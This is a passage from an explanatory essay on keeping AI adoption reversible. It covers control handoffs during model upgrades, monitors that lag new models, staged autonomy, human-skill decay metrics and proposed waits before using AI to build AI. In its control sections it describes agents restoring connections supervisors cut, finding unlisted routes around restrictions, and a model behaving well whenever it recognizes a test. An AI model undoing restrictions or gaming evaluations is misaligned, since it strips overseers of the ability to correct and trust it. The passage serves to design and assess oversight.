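Han and Boyle's remedy is a "control handoff", which puts a new restriction in place before the old one loses its effect. The office could change its payment software so that nobody's benefits stop without an official's signature. Before installing the new model, it would test this change, give supervisors the right to use it and carry over any restrictions already in force. More generally, Han and Boyle want every proposed update to come with a list of the restrictions it preserves, those it replaces and those it leaves without good evidence.

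The office should reject the upgrade if an important restriction falls into that last group and nothing else does the same job. It should also check its monitoring. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a new model can change an agent's behavior overnight while the monitors are still tuned to the old model.

Repairs need the same care as upgrades, because an agent whose job is to keep the network running may treat a connection that a supervisor cut on purpose as a fault and restore it. Han and Boyle would let such an agent propose repairs, but a separate process that the agents cannot change would install only those that keep existing restrictions in force.

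A record can include only the assumptions somebody thought to write down. The office would have caught the new way to close claims because the supplier announced it, but a capable agent might find a route nobody had listed. Han and Boyle also warn against relying on the agents' own reports of who holds which authority, since the supervisor is trying to restrict those same agents.

One proposed way to test this approach is to start several copies of a group of agents from the same history, let each copy learn and delegate work differently, and then give them all the same restriction. Researchers would define the forbidden effect beforehand, so that nobody could make a design look safe by changing the definition later. It would also be useful to find that all the copies responded alike, because that might mean a simple gate is enough.

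### Trends in how much people contribute

An institution can also track how much of its work still involves people. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

That figure is compatible with AI's 75% share of Google's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The two figures measure different things, because a person can steer a change even if AI writes every line of it. Neither shows how many of the changes people could have made without AI, which someone would need to know to judge whether Google could go back.

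One measurement is also a poor guide to the future. At a hypothetical rate of doubling every six months, the 12% share of changes that needed no human contribution would reach 96% in a year and a half. There is some reason not to treat the October figure as stable. In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

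To use the trend as a test, a company would have to choose a threshold in advance. For example, it could decide that if the share of changes needing a person fell below 60%, it would run a fallback exercise before giving AI any more of the work.

Researchers in ecology and climate science also look for statistical signs that a system is approaching a tipping point. As it gets closer, it often recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which scientists call "critical slowing down". Its measurements then vary more widely, and each one looks more like the one before.

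Park and colleagues' equation for human skill behaves in this way. Suppose an employer delegates a fixed share of work, D, and skill has settled at a level H. If something then lowers skill slightly, the gap closes at the rate

λ = βD − α(1 − D)(1 − 2H − ε)

and half of it has gone after a time of ln 2 ÷ λ. The table uses the model's baseline values. Its last column shows how much skill would vary if random disturbances of the same size kept happening.

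| Share of work delegated | Settled level of skill | Time to recover half of a small loss | Variance, relative to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.85 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 0.61 | 37 | 1.8 |
| 60% | 0.15 | 158 | 7.9 |

Recovery already takes almost twice as long at 40% as at 20%, before the steepest loss of skill. The benefits office could check for slower recovery by testing its staff without AI before and after a long holiday or a change in the rules. If staff used to regain their speed in a week and now need two, that is a possible warning.

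Two years of monthly tests would probably not be enough to distinguish 20% delegation from 40%. In the model, two measurements taken ten time units apart have a correlation of about 0.71 at 20% delegation and 0.83 at 40%. An estimate from 24 measurements has a standard error of about 0.14, larger than the difference between the two values.

False alarms are a problem too, because new staff or harder claims can also make results swing more widely. Suppose 100 offices use such a warning system and five are close to a collapse in skill. If the system detects 80% of those five but also flags 15% of the other 95, it raises about 18 alarms, of which four are real. One alarm is a good enough reason to run a fallback exercise, but not to dismiss staff or abandon AI.

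The system can also miss real dangers. Critical slowing down can give a warning when conditions change gradually, but there may be no gradual change to detect if the office dismisses half its staff in one day or the supplier installs a much more capable model.

### Raising autonomy in stages

An institution can use these tests by giving an AI system more autonomy one step at a time. The benefits office could begin with the AI drafting decisions for staff to make. It could then let the AI approve simple claims by itself, and later decide everything except appeals. Before each step, the office would run a fallback exercise, update its revocability records and go back to the previous stage for a week. If it could not go back, or the fallback covered less than 50%, the office would not move on.

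The office would also have to keep its staff until each stage had passed. If it had started with 250 people who could each decide 40 claims, it could have let 125 go and still met the minimum. It failed because it then let another 75 go.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a version of this for AI development itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). One of his five principles for a law on the most advanced models is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

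Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days for itself, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). It has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Axios covered the delay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

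A longer wait is more likely to reveal problems that appear at random during use. Suppose a model behaves dangerously once every 60 days on average. A 14-day wait has about a 21% chance of revealing the problem, a 60-day wait 63% and a 90-day wait 78%. A company could improve these odds by testing many copies at once. But if the model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, a longer wait may not help.

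A wait is also of little use if nobody does anything during it. In 90 days a company could repeat its rollback tests, update its monitors and have some of its researchers work without the new model. The wait would fail if the company could no longer return to the previous model, or if it found a problem and went ahead anyway. Even a successful wait would not show that the company could manage without AI, because the older models would stay in use throughout.

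In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls Dario Amodei's plan a step in the right direction but thinks it falls far short. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and that the United States and China would probably have to slow down together because the United States is not that far ahead. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

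Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This disagreement affects how useful a wait of 60 to 90 days would be. It might be enough for one model if developers can find and fix the important problems in a few months, but it would mostly postpone the same decision if the work takes many years.

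### New models, slow losses and competition

A fallback exercise tests only the AI system and staff that an institution has at the time. The benefits office might pass in March and then install a model that does work nobody there has done by hand, such as comparing each claim with millions of others to detect fraud. Revocability records address this problem best, because a new model triggers a new check. Staged autonomy also helps by limiting what the new model can do until the office has tested it. But neither method can reliably catch a danger that nobody has thought of and that does not appear in a weaker model.

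A short exercise can also miss problems that take time to develop. Suppose an office with 125 staff runs a one-day exercise. Everyone works hard and decides 44 claims each, which brings the office to 55% of its normal output. In the second week of a real outage, tired staff might manage only 36 each per day, and the office would fall to 45% and fail. An occasional two-week exercise for part of the office would reveal this.

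Detecting a loss of skill over several years takes repeated measurement. If the office runs the same exercise every spring and scores 58%, 55% and then 52%, it has passed each time but will probably fail within a year or so. Compulsory practice without AI could slow that decline. The office should also recheck its list of dependencies each time, because the old software or training manuals may disappear while staff still have the skills.

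The hardest objection to answer is that a firm that pays for extra staff and regular exercises may lose customers to one that does not. Writing for the research organization RAND, Jackson argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that resilience can itself be a competitive advantage. Jackson expects accidents to become a normal part of using AI, because companies are adding unpredictable agents to systems that are already complicated and closely connected. In that case, whoever keeps the most benefit after paying for accidents would win, and that may not be whoever adopted AI first.

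Whether a fallback is worth its cost depends on how often serious AI failures happen. Suppose a fallback costs a firm $2 million a year and cuts the cost of a serious failure from $30 million to $5 million. It pays for itself if the chance of such a failure is above 8% a year. But even if the chance is 10%, a rival without a fallback has a 35% chance of going ten years without a failure and saving $20 million. It could use that money to undercut the careful firm and drive it out of business before the first failure.

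Jackson's argument may therefore persuade a firm that can afford to wait, but not one that has to match its rivals' prices this year. Rules such as DORA and the British resilience requirements address that pressure more directly, because every firm they cover has to pay for similar precautions. Amodei's proposed law would do the same for American AI companies, but it would not bind their Chinese competitors, which is why Lifland wants an international agreement.
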